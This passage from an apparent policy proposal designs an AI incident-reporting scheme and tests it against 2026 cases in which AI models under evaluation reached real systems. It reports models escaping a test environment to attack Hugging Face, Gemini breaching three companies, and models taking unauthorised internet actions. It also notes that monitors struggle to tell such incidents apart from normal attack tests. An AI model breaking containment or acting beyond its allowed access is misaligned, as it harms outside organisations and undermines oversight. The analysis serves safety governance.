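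If a member hid incidents, leaked reports or used them to gain a commercial advantage, the scheme would first write to its chief executive. The next penalty would be losing access to the detailed analyses, and the last would be removal by a vote of the directors who have no ties to any member. A removed developer should still receive urgent warnings, because its customers have done nothing wrong.

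Some of these choices have evidence behind them, and others are judgement.

| Choice | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral non-profit | ASIAS shows that it can work | That it would work better than an association or an agency, which nobody has tested |
| Contractors as members | The 2026 incidents, which are a single case | That contractors would report frankly about their own clients |
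| Broad list of events | Most PICS reports concern chemicals outside the treaty tables | The five items |
| Short first report | Macrae's argument from aviation and health care, which he didn't test | Two days and ten fields |
| Warning after one report | The near misses before Flight 514 and Three Mile Island | Sending it within a day |
| Feedback to reporters | English hospitals where staff heard about changes had slightly higher reporting rates | That companies would respond like hospital staff |
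| Outside audit | Reviews of patient records found many events that staff hadn't reported | Once a year |
| Gradual penalties | None beyond simple models of cooperation | The order of the steps |

### Four developers and one contractor

Most of the dates come from the companies' statements. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August and said Irregular had told it about the incident on 29 July. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August and blamed an error in Irregular's set-up, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information had already reported the case, citing unnamed sources (Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta had learned of it from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report.

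Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google at the end of July (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026)), but Google confirmed the events only on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (2026)).

Irregular has since confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concern the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin dates the incidents to May, although Anthropic's earliest were in April.

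The right-hand column applies the proposed deadlines to these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the scheme would have added |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's earliest incidents | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| May | Google's three incidents | Nothing, because nobody at Google knew |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, in a separate incident | A request that members search their own tests |
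| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents | |
| 26 July | | Anthropic's first report due |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and sent notices to the three organisations | Warning to all members, and calls to Irregular's other clients |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI | |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account and named Irregular | |
| 31 July | | OpenAI's first report due, allowing a match |
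| By 2 August | Irregular had told Meta and Google | Their first reports due |
| 4 August | OpenAI published its account | |
| 5 August | Meta confirmed its case | |
| 14 August | Irregular published its account | |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its case | |

The second report would have made a match possible on 31 July. Both reports would have named Irregular and described a test that the developer wrongly believed was cut off from the internet. The contractor's name alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since at least four of the Forum's six members used Irregular. Naming the affected organisation would have provided much stronger evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI each described a fictional target that shared its name with a real website, and Irregular says models from several customers mistook one real site for part of the test. If both reports had named that site, an analyst could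 have connected them within minutes.

After the match, the receiving body could have sent developers a second warning that several of them had had the same problem with one contractor's tests. It could have asked each developer to search every test the contractor had run for it that year, check that no fictional company had the name of a real one, and notify any organisation the developer's model had reached.

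This would have been a limited improvement. Anthropic published its account, with the contractor's name, the day before the match would have occurred. The warning after the first report would have reached OpenAI only two days before Irregular told the company. The scheme's main advantage would have been a fuller count, since its staff would have known about all four developers by 2 August, 47 days before Google's public confirmation.

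Small differences in a scheme's rules can determine whether its warnings arrive in time. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday. Under SAFE's limit of four business days, as reported by Axios, its report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, the same day Anthropic made the incidents public. A scheme that waited for two matching reports before warning anyone would also have been too late.

The test is also easy to pass, because several of the form's fields come from the same incidents used to test it. The form may work less well for future incidents, which may not involve a contractor.

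### Similar incidents with different causes

Two other cases that summer looked similar. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, and models in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the internet. The Irish Times connects Irregular with the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's account treats that attack as separate, as does Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular wasn't involved in the British case either.

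The causes differed too. At Hugging Face the models broke through a barrier meant to contain them. In Irregular's tests a barrier was missing by mistake. The British institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic. An analyst who sorted the cases by effect, type of test and month would have grouped them all together and perhaps blamed one contractor for everything. The fields for the contractor and for intended access would have shown that the cases were different.

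Yet the Hugging Face case helped Anthropic, which began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents with a different cause. Warnings should therefore mention effects. The case is also a point in favour of publicity, because anyone could act on OpenAI's public disclosure.

A broad warning might have helped the British institute as well. According to OpenAI, the institute's test began on 25 July and its security monitoring detected the problem on 28 July. A warning on 27 July would have arrived while the test was running. The institute could reasonably have ignored a warning that mentioned only accidental internet access, because its own access was deliberate. A warning that models were attacking real systems during tests would have been harder to dismiss.

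### Finding the incidents sooner

Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. Even if Anthropic's earliest incident happened on the last day of April, Anthropic took 85 days to find it. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

If Anthropic had found that incident within a week, its report would have been due by 9 May, and a warning could have gone out on 10 May. Google's incidents happened at some point in May, so the warning might have prevented some or all of them. That would have been far more useful than sending the July warning two days earlier.

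The incidents were hard to detect, though. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Because the tests themselves consist of attacks, monitoring software that looks for signs of an attack can't easily distinguish an incident from a normal test. A simpler check would be to confirm, before each test, that a supposedly sealed environment can't reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of this kind would have helped. A scheme could collect the results, so that failed checks are reported as flaws before any model exploits them.

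### Companies that stay silent

Google decided it didn't need to tell the public, because its model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. It also compared the events to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find their flaws, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. But these three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws, as companies that offer bug bounties do.

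Under the proposed rules, the events would count as incidents whether or not they caused damage, but nobody outside Google can know whether it would have reported them. It might have been willing to tell a confidential body, since its stated reasons were about publicity and it said it had told the three companies and notified authorities.

If Google and Meta had said nothing, the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI would still have matched. The receiving body would have known from its list of suppliers that Google and Meta used Irregular, and both companies would have had to answer its warning. A company can forget to send a report or persuade itself that an event doesn't qualify, but answering "not affected" after Irregular had told it otherwise would be a lie that the auditor might find.

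If Anthropic had been the only developer to report, the scheme would have depended on Irregular to learn whether other developers were affected. On 7 August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem, and it timed its own account to follow its customers' statements. A contractor with about 35 employees and a few very large clients has good reason to let them speak first. The scheme's contracts would have to let Irregular report the number of affected clients without naming them. Even then, it might hesitate to report its own mistake.

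If all five had stayed silent, the scheme would have had only its yearly audit to rely on. An audit in June might have found the connections to outside addresses, but one in March would have been too early to find them, and the next would not have come until 2027.
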